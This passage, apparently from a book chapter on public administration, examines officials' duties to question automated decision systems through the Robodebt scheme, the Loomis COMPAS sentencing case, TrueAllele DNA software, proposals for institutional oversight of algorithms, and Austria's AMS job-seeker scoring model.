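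The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, might have stopped the scheme in 2017. He asked Social Services for its earlier legal advice. Officials gave him the 2014 warning but falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the process to address it. In April he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited his report as independent proof that the scheme was lawful, although Human Services staff had contributed heavily to it.

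### Colleen Taylor's warnings

Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer in Queensland. In the podcast *The woman who exposed Robodebt*, she recalls a manager announcing at a 2015 briefing that staff would average the tax data. She and her colleagues immediately asked how that could work, because they had always tried to avoid averaging. Managers also told them to stop looking at information already in people's files.

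In early 2016 Taylor wrote to her supervisor and to the help desk for compliance staff that she was concerned averaging would produce false debts. A year later, newspapers carried many reports of wrong debts, including an account of a young man's suicide. On 25 January 2017 the department told staff that there had "been no change" in how it assessed income or calculated debts. In February, Taylor emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, alleging that the department was in effect "stealing" from the people it served. Campbell testified that she had not read all of Taylor's documents and had passed them to "the relevant line area", the part of the department that dealt with the matter. The Northern Daily Leader reported that Campbell did not send them to the department's lawyers. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor retired in mid-2017 with her warnings unheeded.

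She was not the only person to object. Tyson Fawcett, a director at the tax office, asked Human Services in 2017 to "cease and desist" from using tax data until it had given assurances about that use. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reports that the department insisted on continuing. Others spoke only in private or much later. Johnson (2023) describes anonymous submissions to the Royal Commission in which staff, still afraid of repercussions, wrote that they and their bosses had known the debts were illegal. The submissions do not show how common that knowledge was, since staff who had noticed nothing had little reason to write in.

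### Refunds and findings against officials

In November 2019, in a case brought by a woman named Amato, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel debts of A$1.751 billion. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, which may include people who had not repaid anything. The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day set for trial.

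Investigations of individual officials took until September 2024, when the Public Service Commissioner reported that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. According to The Conversation's *Two former federal departmental heads breached public service code 25 times*, Campbell accounted for 12 of these breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, for 13. Both had left the public service and faced no penalty. Leon maintained that she had acted with integrity. The sanctions recommended for the four officials still in the service included reprimands, fines and demotions.

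The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate because it expected little new evidence and could neither punish anyone nor compensate victims (The Canberra Times, *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*). It reversed that decision and began an investigation in April 2025. On 11 March 2026, it announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither case will go to prosecutors, because the pair's key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial (NACC, *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt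 Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the finding that he had not acted corruptly and argued that it cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

Wilson had raised concerns about averaging in January 2015, so she already knew about the objection she later helped to hide. More inquiry would not have helped in her case. A duty to inquire protects people like Leah only if officials must also disclose what they find.

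### Who could have found out what

No single official could see everything that was wrong with Robodebt, but several of its faults were visible to people with quite ordinary jobs.

| Fact | Who could find it out |
|---|---|
| An averaged debt can differ from the one that payslips show | A compliance officer with an old file |
| The department had changed its procedure, whatever it told staff | Any officer who had worked there before 2015 |
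| Lawyers had doubted the method in 2014 | Senior officials in both departments |
| Tribunal members kept rejecting averaged debts | Human Services' legal staff, since the tribunal did not publish the rulings |
| Most online debts rested on averages | Staff with access to the figures for the whole scheme |

A frontline official can begin by asking whether the system gives the right result for a file whose answer she knows. Taylor's colleagues could have taken old cases, in which employers had supplied exact payments, and averaged the yearly totals instead. If a system is wrong in a share *q* of files, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files will include at least one error is

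1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 95 per cent, as in the department's own test, she would find a discrepancy more than 99 per cent of the time by checking two files. If a system were wrong in only 5 per cent of files, she would have a 40 per cent chance of finding an error by checking ten. Such a check takes an hour and catches large faults. It would not have uncovered the bias in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which lay in the choice of files.

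She can also ask which legal provision allows the decision. Somebody should be able to name it, even if she cannot interpret it. The Robodebt letters told people that they had to supply information but did not invoke any of the legal powers to demand it. The penalty required proof that a person had failed to report a change in income, which an average could not provide. An officer who asked for the provision and was told only "we have always done this" would have had reason to doubt that the decision was lawful.

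Repeated complaints are her third source of evidence. One caller who disputes a debt may be mistaken or lying, but if ten callers in a week say they worked for only part of the year, the officer has reason to suspect the method, even if she cannot verify any of their accounts.

Managers have to inquire before anyone complains. Miller, in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?*, groups the legal requirements for good administrative decisions under four headings. Miller, the Ombudsman of New South Wales, warns that errors in automated systems may not be obvious to any particular person they affect. For Robodebt, his headings translate into questions that managers should have answered before the first letter went out:

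- Proper authorisation: does the law let the department raise a debt on an average?
- Appropriate procedures: can people realistically see the claim against them and answer it?
- Appropriate assessment: does the figure represent income in the fortnights that count?
- Adequate documentation: can someone explain how the department reached each debt?

The scheme failed on every point. The managers also misjudged how much money there was to recover, an error they could have spotted without any legal knowledge. Officers had already examined the 20,000 or so most suspicious files from each year and had probably found most of the overpaid money, so the remaining files were bound to yield less.

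The lawyers' job was to settle whether the scheme had legal authority and to make sure decision-makers could not ignore the answer. If legal advice is left in draft, an agency can say that it has received no final advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Social Services, within three months of receiving draft advice, either have it finalised or record why not. It also recommended that proposals sent to Cabinet include legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions. For frontline staff, it proposed consultation on new programmes and a proper way to give feedback. These changes are sensible, but Robodebt's managers had received plenty of feedback and chosen not to act on it.

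Qian (2026), in *Challenging a ‘Hurt First, Fix Later’ Algorithmic System*, would go further and make public authorities liable for careless design. She draws on *Home Office v Dorset Yacht*, an English case about young offenders in an institution with deliberately relaxed controls. The court treated the relaxed controls as a matter of policy, but held that staff still had to supervise the boys carefully. By the same reasoning, a government may choose to pursue old overpayments, but must take care in how its program calculates them. The Robodebt class action ended without a ruling on negligence, so Australian courts have not settled whether such a duty exists.

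### When not knowing is an excuse

Ignorance excuses an official who had no good reason to inquire, or who inquired as well as her position allowed and still did not find out, but not one who is ignorant because she failed to make inquiries that were part of her job.

When the website failed, Human Services brought in many temporary staff to answer questions. One of these workers, told in her first week that nothing had changed, had no old procedure to compare with the new one, so she could reasonably believe what she was told. Her excuse would weaken as she listened to more callers, and she would have none once she had worked through a file like Leah's.

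Two of the officials who developed the scheme, Jayson Ryman and Scott Britton, had a similar excuse at first. They wrongly thought that their proposal was covered by a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging in particular circumstances. Neither was a lawyer, and the commission found no evidence that they knew in mid-2014 that their plan was unlawful. But it concluded that both saw Social Services' objections in January 2015, although they testified that they had not known of the advice. After that, an honest misreading of the act no longer excused them.

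A junior official who never suspected that averaging might be unlawful has a fair defence, because her duty to inquire normally begins when something gives her cause for doubt. But the head of a department has to make sure that a scheme affecting hundreds of thousands of people is lawful whether or not she has doubts, just as a pilot has to check the fuel before every flight. The Public Service Commissioner applied a standard of this kind in finding that Campbell restarted averaging in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts might be inaccurate.

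Campbell admitted to a "lack of curiosity", according to InDaily's *Bureaucrat who ‘took credit’ for robodebt to front inquiry again* (2023). In the email, Taylor accused the responsible team of taking money unlawfully, so that team's managers were the wrong people to judge it. Passing an email to the responsible team is usually reasonable, since the head of a large department cannot read every document that staff send her. Ignorance also does not explain all of Campbell's conduct, because the commission found that she knew the "no change" message to staff was false.

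The case of Ms Musolino, the department's chief counsel at the time, is harder to judge. She told the commission that a legal review in 2017 would have been one more review when the department was already struggling with the Ombudsman, parliament and the press. Public Spectrum's *Robodebt scheme not reviewed due to ‘stretched resources’* recounts that the Ombudsman's report then reassured the department. A busy lawyer may often rely on an independent body, but the department's own lawyers needed to determine whether it had authority to average incomes, and tribunal members were answering that question differently. The staff shortage was a better reason to suspend the debts than to postpone the review, since every week of delay brought thousands more letters.

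### When an official asks and nobody answers

An official who has raised a serious doubt and received no proper answer can refuse to act, report the matter to someone else, or continue under protest. The right choice depends on her role in the case and what she knows about it.

Suppose an officer can see from Leah's payslips that Leah earned nothing before January, but a manager tells the officer to raise the debt anyway. The officer should refuse, because she would be claiming money she knows Leah does not owe. The program or a colleague may still raise the debt, but the officer can attach the payslips and record why she refused, which will help if Leah appeals.

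If there are no payslips and the officer only suspects the average is wrong, she has less reason to refuse outright and more reason to insist on getting evidence. An official who rejects every rule she considers unlawful will sometimes be mistaken, and the Boston housing staff who evaded the integration rule also thought they knew better. Open refusal is easier to defend than a secret workaround because her superiors can answer it, correct her or change the rule.

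Continuing under protest makes most sense for officers whose work can still reduce the harm. An officer answering the phones could tell callers that the department had assumed they worked all year, and that a bank statement might show otherwise. If every officer who understood this had resigned, callers would have reached only officers who did not understand it. But protesting does not help the people against whom an officer keeps raising debts. If she objects in March, and by September has had no reply and is still processing averaged incomes, she needs to take the matter further or stop doing that part of the job.

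Taylor went to her supervisor, then the help desk, then the head of the department, which is a reasonable order. An officer's report is harder to dismiss if she includes one complete file, with the averaged debt next to the correct one, and asks for the legal provision in writing. If the people who run the system also control the reply, she has to go to someone outside their chain of command. In early 2017 the Ombudsman was asking about this change, and a compliance officer's account of the old and new procedures would have contradicted what the departments were telling him. It might not have changed his conclusion, but he would have had evidence that the departments had not selected.

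Staff who question a system like Robodebt take real risks, and they should not have to rely on courage. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reported renewed calls for better whistleblower protection after the NACC published its findings. Other agencies can sometimes refuse to cooperate with less personal risk to their staff. Robodebt could not run without income data from the tax office, so if that office had withheld the data until Human Services showed a legal basis, it would have had far more effect than one officer refusing to process a file.

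## The Loomis sentencing case: testing a tool before it is used

A compliance officer could show the flaw in Robodebt's averaging with two old files and a calculator, but the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in La Crosse, Wisconsin, could not test Loomis's risk score this way because the company that made the scoring program kept its workings secret. Loomis appealed, and in 2016 the state's highest court let judges keep using such scores, largely because a judge can depart from them.

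Agencies defend their own systems in the same way. Allegheny County has answered criticism of its screening tool by stressing that supervisors have "full discretion" over which calls to investigate. The Loomis case also bears directly on officials, because Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose the program in 2012 for its own staff, and the court expected judges to treat the scores much as the department told its staff to.

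### The score in the sentencing report

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included results from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff plan treatment and supervision. COMPAS compares a person's criminal record and interview answers with data on a larger group and gives scores from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales, which cover misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

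The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to be used to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them. The judge told Loomis that he had been identified through COMPAS as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

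Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing that he could not check the accuracy of a secret program, that it assessed him using data about other people, and that it used his sex as a factor. An expert witness testified that a judge could not tell whether COMPAS was comparing a defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

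### A score that may inform but not decide

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his scores, including an answer that recorded 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. These options help a defendant whose record contains a mistake, but they do little for someone who accepts that he has 12 arrests and suspects that the program gives them too much weight.

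The research on COMPAS was mixed. A New York study put its accuracy at 71 per cent. In 2007, researchers in California advised the state against using it for individuals. A later Californian study found it reliable for predicting general reoffending but not violence. The news organisation ProPublica found that in one Florida county COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this finding. Four years after the department adopted COMPAS, nobody had completed a study of how well it worked in Wisconsin.

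The court ruled that a score may not decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must include warnings that the program is secret, that it describes groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest racial bias, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and that it was not developed for sentencing. Otherwise, the court trusted judges' discretion and expected them to disagree with scores when appropriate, as the department's staff were free to do. The department had predicted in its guidance that staff would disagree with about 10 per cent of scores, but a predicted rate does not help anyone identify which scores to reject.

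Two judges who agreed with the result had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that courts may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, by which she meant depend on it. Justice Abrahamson thought the court's own "lack of understanding" of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the majority had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief. The court was therefore asking trial judges to weigh a tool it had not managed to understand. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who expected a high score to make the minimum sentence much less likely regardless of the warnings.

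Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, finds a contradiction in the ruling. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no point in having one that can only support a sentence the judge would have imposed anyway. This is a fair criticism of how the court decided Loomis's own case. But the court's general rule allows scores more influence, because a judge's other reasons will often support several different sentences, and because the court let judges use scores to set conditions such as drug tests or electronic monitoring. It also let them use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is hard to reconcile with its ban on using scores to decide who goes there.

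### Testing the tool instead of trusting the judge

Cutts (2023), in *Supervising Automated Decisions*, argues that the court was wrong to rely on the judge's discretion for protection, because discretion cannot repair an unfit tool. If a program makes more errors about one group or counts facts that it should ignore, a judge who sees only the score cannot know which scores to discount, or by how much. Somebody has to test the program before a judge sees its scores. Cutts distinguishes three ways of doing this.

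| Kind of assessment | What the tester does | What it can show | Needs access to the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Examines the program's inner workings | How it turns facts into a prediction | Yes |
| Statistical | Runs it on many cases and records the results | How often it is wrong, and about whom | No |
| Normative | Changes one fact at a time and watches the prediction | Which facts affect the result, so that people can ask whether they should | No |

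The statistical test should compare the program with people, since a mediocre program may still be more accurate than they are. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the marks of 162 first-year students. A formula used only their high school rank and their score on an aptitude test. University counsellors had both figures, along with interviews and tests of personality and vocation. The formula was slightly more accurate. The two figures accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in students' results but 49 per cent of the variation in the counsellors' predictions, so the counsellors had given them too much weight and made little systematic use of the other information.

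A tool that is accurate overall can still make more errors for some groups than for others. Doctors set doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with formulas developed mostly from groups in which more than 95 per cent of patients had European ancestry. The formulas give Black patients doses that are too low. Cutts also cites a score that ranks patients for liver transplants. Women were 19 per cent more likely to die while waiting than men with the same score. An agency therefore has to break down a tool's test results by group.

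### Predictions about what a person will do

Cutts argues that the standard a program must meet depends on what it predicts. Some programs predict something other than the future conduct of the person affected, such as whether a treatment will work or whether two DNA samples match. Cutts would accept such a program if it is at least as accurate as people working without it and distributes its errors no worse than they do. Nobody would need to know the reasons for a particular result.

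She asks for more when a program predicts what the person affected will do, for example whether he will commit a crime or be a good employee. It must meet three conditions:

- It is accurate, and the risk of error falls evenly.
- It uses only facts about what the person has done.
- The person had a fair chance to find out that those actions could have these consequences.

The reasoning comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Suppose a city has to dig up hazardous waste, which will release some chemicals into the air. The city may go ahead if it fences the site and warns residents so that they can stay away. Punishment also puts people at risk for the sake of public safety, and the state should give them a real opportunity to avoid it. A man has that opportunity when his punishment depends on whether he steals a car, but not when it depends on whether his parents separated when he was six.

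COMPAS fails this test. Its fuller assessment covers family background, friends, school performance, leisure, and how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Cutts concludes that a judge should give such a prediction no weight at all, whereas the court only told judges to be careful with it. They also disagree about gender. The court accepted its use because it made the scores more accurate, while Cutts objects that a person's sex is not something they have done.

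Her other example is the Opioid Risk Tool, a ten-item questionnaire that helps doctors assess whether a patient might misuse strong painkillers. It counts a family history of drug abuse and, for women only, sexual abuse before adolescence as risk factors. Its developer wanted doctors to watch some patients more closely, but doctors have used it to refuse or withdraw treatment, so women in severe pain have suffered because they were sexually abused as children. COMPAS likewise moved from planning treatment to helping justify prison sentences. When a tool's use changes in this way, an agency's earlier tests do not cover the new use.

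The unfairness that Cutts describes would remain without the software, because Wisconsin tells officials who write sentencing reports to consider a defendant's hygiene, use of public benefits and friends.

Cutts's conditions suit prison better than child protection. A screener has to ask whether a parent's illness puts a child in danger, even though the parent didn't choose the illness. Cutts says only that people should have the chance to avoid a burden "wherever possible", which allows for such cases. It can also be hard to tell which test applies. One of Allegheny's two models predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Formally, this is a prediction about officials, but the parents' conduct affects it and the parents face the investigation. If the agency could choose the easier test by describing its prediction as one about officials, the stricter test would protect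 very few people.

The chapter's argument allows some uses of opaque software, although its summary says that using such software to decide how to treat people is unjustified, however much humans are involved. Under the argument, an opaque program may be used to predict something other than the person's conduct if it passes a statistical test. It may also be used to predict conduct if a tester can establish which facts it uses by changing them one at a time. The argument is a better guide than the summary because it identifies when secrecy does harm. However, a tester needs a working copy of the program to vary the facts, and a company can refuse to provide one as easily as it can refuse to disclose the code.

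### TrueAllele and the limits of a good record

Cutts's example of a secret program that could pass is TrueAllele, which separates the DNA of several people mixed in one sample. Analysts relying on judgement alone had handled such mixtures poorly. In *Commonwealth v. Foley*, a Pennsylvania murder case, investigators found DNA from a second person under the victim's fingernail. Mark Perlin, whose company makes TrueAllele, testified that this DNA matched Foley's. Foley objected that no outside scientist could check a secret program. The appeal court replied that scientists can test a program's reliability without its code, and Cutts agrees, as long as the tests are robust enough. For example, a laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check whether the program identifies them.

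Testing only whether a method picks out the right person does not establish which number a jury should hear. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Ralph Skundrich* (2024), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania recalled that three experts had worked from the same laboratory data on Foley. They estimated the chance that another white person would match at 1 in 13,000, 1 in 23 million and, using TrueAllele, 1 in 189 billion. All three found Foley's DNA consistent with the sample, so all three methods could pass such a test despite their different estimates.

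Testing cannot confirm a number like Perlin's directly. If a program declares a false match in a share *p* of tests, the chance that *n* tests produce no false match is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance of seeing no false match in *n* tests falls to about 5 per cent when the true rate of false matches, *p*, is 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a false match, the true rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. The figure of 1 in 189 billion comes from the program's statistical model of genetics, so someone has to examine the model and how the code applies it.

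The number is also easy to misread. It is the chance that an unrelated person's DNA would match the sample. Cutts describes it as the chance that the DNA came from someone other than Foley, which is different. At 1 in 13,000, about 100 people in a county of 1.3 million would match, and a match alone would only show that Foley was one of them. The confusion matters little at 1 in 189 billion, but most scores that officials see are far less extreme.

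By 2021 prosecutors and police had used the DNA software TrueAllele in more than 850 criminal cases, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). Even the scientists who published peer-reviewed studies of it had never seen its code. American courts disagree about whether to let outsiders examine the code. Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) reports that a New Jersey appeal court allowed an independent expert to do so before a hearing on whether to admit the evidence. In *The People v. John Wakefield* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals held that scientists generally accept TrueAllele's approach, and that the trial court had been right to refuse the defence access to the code.

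Skundrich was serving at least 65 years for a sexual assault. The county laboratory had estimated the chance of a coincidental match with a stain on the victim's T-shirt at 1 in 630,000. TrueAllele calculated that a match with Skundrich was 4.4 quadrillion times more likely than a coincidence. In October 2024 the court ordered a hearing on whether his trial lawyer had failed him by not asking for the code and the documents on how the company had tested it.

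Reviewing a program's code as well as its results is useful because ordinary tests may never trigger a fault that appears only with unusual samples. EFF, an American digital rights group, recalls a similar case in which a defence team found serious flaws in the code of another DNA program. Some faults also arise after testing ends. A test that used the proper inputs would have missed the database queries that fed zeros into Allegheny's scores, so an agency has to keep checking a program while officials are using it.

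### When the official knows something the tool does not

Cutts concludes that officials should not override a program's predictions if it makes fewer errors than people and distributes them no worse. If it does worse, she argues, they should not use it until somebody has improved it. She calls the Wisconsin court's middle course "an unhappy compromise".

Suppose a probation officer must decide how closely to supervise Mr Dean. A well-tested program, which predicts burglary better than she does and meets all of Cutts's conditions, rates him as high-risk. Last month a car accident left him unable to walk, and the program has no field for that. Leaving the prediction unchanged would be absurd, because the program earned its good record on people who were physically able to commit burglary. Cutts says that an individual decision must not ignore relevant information about the person, and she approves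 of a doctor who puts an elderly patient on a ventilator because the patient is otherwise healthy. Her ban on overrides conflicts with that principle whenever the program was not given a relevant fact.

She could reasonably reply that officials see too many exceptions. Suppose the program makes correct predictions in 900 of 1,000 files. Ten of the 1,000 contain a fact as decisive as Mr Dean's accident, and the program is wrong in eight of those ten. An officer who overrides the program only in these ten files raises the number of correct decisions to 906. If the officer also treats 40 ordinary files as exceptional, she will typically reverse 36 correct predictions and fix four wrong ones, lowering the total to 874.

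This supports a narrow exception. The agency could let the officer override a prediction when she can document a fact that the program did not use and explain how it bears on what the program predicts. A hospital report on Mr Dean's injury would qualify, but her feeling that he has changed for the better would not. The program's designers should also hear about each such fact, so that they can add those that recur to the program.

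Cutts does leave officials some judgement after the prediction. If a DNA test were right only 97 per cent of the time, a jury should allow for that when it decides on guilt. That does not help with Mr Dean, because the problem in his case is the prediction itself.

The rule against using a worse tool also has an exception, because a less accurate program can help an office find the files that need a second look. Suppose an official is right in 80 per cent of her files and a program in 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 62 per cent of files, and about 90 per cent of those answers will be right. In the other 38 per cent she will be right less than two-thirds of the time, so a colleague should check those files. But she must record her own answer before she sees the program's, or she may repeat its mistakes.

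### Green's case against relying on review

Cutts compares a program with people who work without it. But whether an agency gains from a program often depends on what happens when officials use it, and Green criticizes governments for not having found this out.

He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that tell public bodies how people should oversee algorithms. They take three approaches.

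| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that software makes alone | 20 | Data protection laws in Europe and Kenya | An agency can avoid the rule by adding someone who approves everything |
| Preserve officials' discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often override the wrong outputs |
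| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | None of the documents defines it, and the usual remedies may not work |

The documents that call for meaningful involvement mostly say that officials should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at spotting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, once they had seen a risk score.

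He draws two criticisms from this. The first is that the evidence does not support the policies, because people cannot reliably do what the policies require. He puts this too strongly. The Allegheny screeners did correct many wrong scores, as he acknowledges, and most participants in the Dutch experiments resisted a doubtful one. But an agency cannot assume that its own staff will do as well, and staff in some places clearly have not. When London police tested live facial recognition, officers believed the computer's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct.

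His second criticism is that promises of human review lead people to accept flawed systems and shift the blame for them onto the people who use them. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition program wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief spoke of "sloppy" work. By the chief's account, the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the system or decided to use it on the residents of a largely Black city.

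This criticism holds even if review improves, because a reviewer who corrects wrong matches still cannot decide whether the police should scan faces at all.

### Making the agency justify the system first

Green proposes "institutional oversight," in which the main safeguard is the agency rather than the individual official. Before anyone uses a system, the agency would have to justify both the system and the form of human review it plans.

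In the first stage, the agency writes a report. It first considers whether the proposed use would be unacceptable no matter how accurate the program is. Green thinks police facial recognition is one such use. If the use is permissible, the agency assesses how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the program is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
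|---|---|---|
| Program deserves little trust | Mainly people, with the program only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| Program deserves much trust | Mainly the program | Mainly people, with the program only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people to work with the program must show that the combination works. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the officials who will use the system. Once the system is in use, the agency should keep monitoring how officials respond to it, for instance by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group.

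In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the system without approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The council then discusses it at an open meeting and can refuse permission.

Under this scheme, COMPAS would have had no place in Loomis's sentencing. The decision requires a lot of discretion, and a secret program that nobody had validated in Wisconsin did not deserve much trust. TrueAllele is a harder case. Green would require access to its code, training data and development history, while Cutts would accept good test results. Green's requirement is reasonable for public agencies because they can write access into the contract before they buy, whereas a defendant who asks for the code after his arrest has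 no such bargaining power.

A single pilot could answer both Cutts's question and Green's. The agency would take a few hundred old files with known outcomes. One group of officials would decide them unaided, another group would decide them with the program, and the program would also decide them by itself. Comparing the program with the unaided officials would answer Cutts's question. Green's question is whether officials using the program do better than both the unaided officials and the program alone. The Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruiters and bankers did not have the program decide alone.

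Testing a tool before using it takes time, and citizens may have to live with poor human decisions while they wait for something better. A city council may be no better than the Wisconsin court at understanding error rates. But its members can ask whether anyone has measured them, and the Wisconsin court could have required that measurement before it allowed the scores.

### What happens before use in practice

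Green found in 2022 that several policies required agencies or vendors to assess a program's accuracy and fairness in advance, but none required them to test how officials and the program worked together. More recent evidence from the United Kingdom suggests that even the program often gets little scrutiny. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) describes gaps in this scrutiny from the design of government systems through to their use.

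The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps a register of at least 55 automated systems that the government has used. For at least 29 of them, nobody outside government knows who developed the software. One system selects immigration cases for officers to pursue. It takes account of nationality, age and another legally protected characteristic, which the government blacked out in the documents it released. An officer who receives a case from this system is in much the same position as the Toeslagen official, and the public cannot ask the developer how the system selects cases because it does not know who the developer is.

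Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards see little sign that anyone checks such systems against data protection, equality and human rights law while they are being designed or bought. Parliament would debate a new rule, but it does not examine code that has the same effect. If someone later sues, the court may defer to the government without looking at the data. Buying in a hurry makes this worse. In March 2020 the health service hired the American company Palantir to help build a store of COVID-19 data, for £1 and without competing bids. The contract became public only after privacy campaigners asked about it, and the government extended it for £23.5 million. It remained unclear whether anyone had carried out an impact assessment.

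They propose that the law require an impact assessment before a public body uses a system, either during design or before purchase. They also want the government's duty to be candid with courts to include audits of algorithms, so that judges can see how a disputed system works.

It is much less clear how often an assessment has stopped or changed a system. Registers are a poor guide, since a program that an agency abandoned at the planning stage may never appear in one. The clearest cases of stopped systems in Green's account are the bans on police facial recognition in several American jurisdictions. Legislators who rejected the whole practice passed those bans, so the bans are not evidence that an agency will reject its own project after assessing it.

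Agencies have gone ahead with tools despite what they learned from testing them. Australia's Department of Human Services launched Robodebt although its test had gone badly, and the Polish ministry used its test to hit target shares. Toeslagen's management adopted the data protection assessment of its risk model only after shutting the model down. Agencies can easily ignore or postpone an assessment that nobody outside the project can enforce.

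The British government has been in a hurry to adopt AI, and in early 2025 said it wanted to see it "mainlined into the veins" of the country. It had already tried out a chatbot for its website and language models to analyse responses to public consultations and draft answers to parliamentary questions. Trials like these can reveal a great deal, provided the agency decides beforehand what would count as failure. For the drafting tool, it could have staff compare 200 drafts with the original documents and drop the tool if more than a stated number left out something important. If it sets that number only after seeing the results, almost any pilot can count as a success.

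## The Austrian job-seeker score and European rules on human review

Austria's public employment service planned to require its advisers to use a statistical score for every job seeker from January 2021. It assured critics that an adviser would always make the final decision. European and Austrian judges have since held that whether a program made the decision depends on how heavily officials rely on the score, as well as on whether they have the power to decide differently. An agency's legal duties can therefore change with the habits of its staff.

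### What the model predicted

Austria's Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS) advises job seekers and pays for support such as training. In 2016 it began to develop a model called AMAS, the German abbreviation for "labour market opportunities assistance system". The model estimated the probability that a person would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. Nearly a million people a year in Austria experienced unemployment, according to *Jedem Arbeitslosen das Seine?* ("To each unemployed person his own?"), a Wiener Zeitung commentary published before the model's launch.

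A ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), lists the ten facts the model used: age group, sex, group of countries of origin, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, earlier career, the regional labour market, and how long the AMS had been handling the case. The model did not use motivation, debts, addiction, housing or the person's capacity to help themselves. The result put each person in one of three groups. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the support planned for each group.

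| Group | Predicted chances | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| Service clients | High | Rapid placement in a job |
| Advice clients | Medium | Intensive support, with access to every service |
| Care clients | Low | 90 to 95 per cent of the measures, but no expensive specialist training |

The AMS wanted to spend its money where it would have the most effect. Wiener Zeitung pointed out that the service had always sorted people into target groups, such as older workers or the long-term unemployed, and that each group implied a forecast, which the model only made explicit. This is a fair reply to objections to forecasting itself. But the AMS also has a legal duty to offer suitable support to people at particular risk of unemployment, and under the new plan a forecast of poor job prospects could exclude them from the most expensive help.

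The model also estimated a job-seeker's chance of finding work, whereas the AMS needed to know how much its support would improve that chance. Suppose a course would raise one woman's chance from 20 to 50 per cent and one man's from 55 to 60. She would gain far more from the course, but the model would rank him higher. An adviser could therefore have good reason to accept the model's forecast but reject the group it assigned to a job-seeker.

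### The adviser's last word

Under AMS guidelines, advisers were to use the score as a starting point for discussing job-seekers' prospects with them, choose the group, and record any disagreement from the job-seeker. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) use the Austrian model to examine what happens to transparency and procedural fairness when public bodies adopt algorithms for the sake of efficiency and objectivity.

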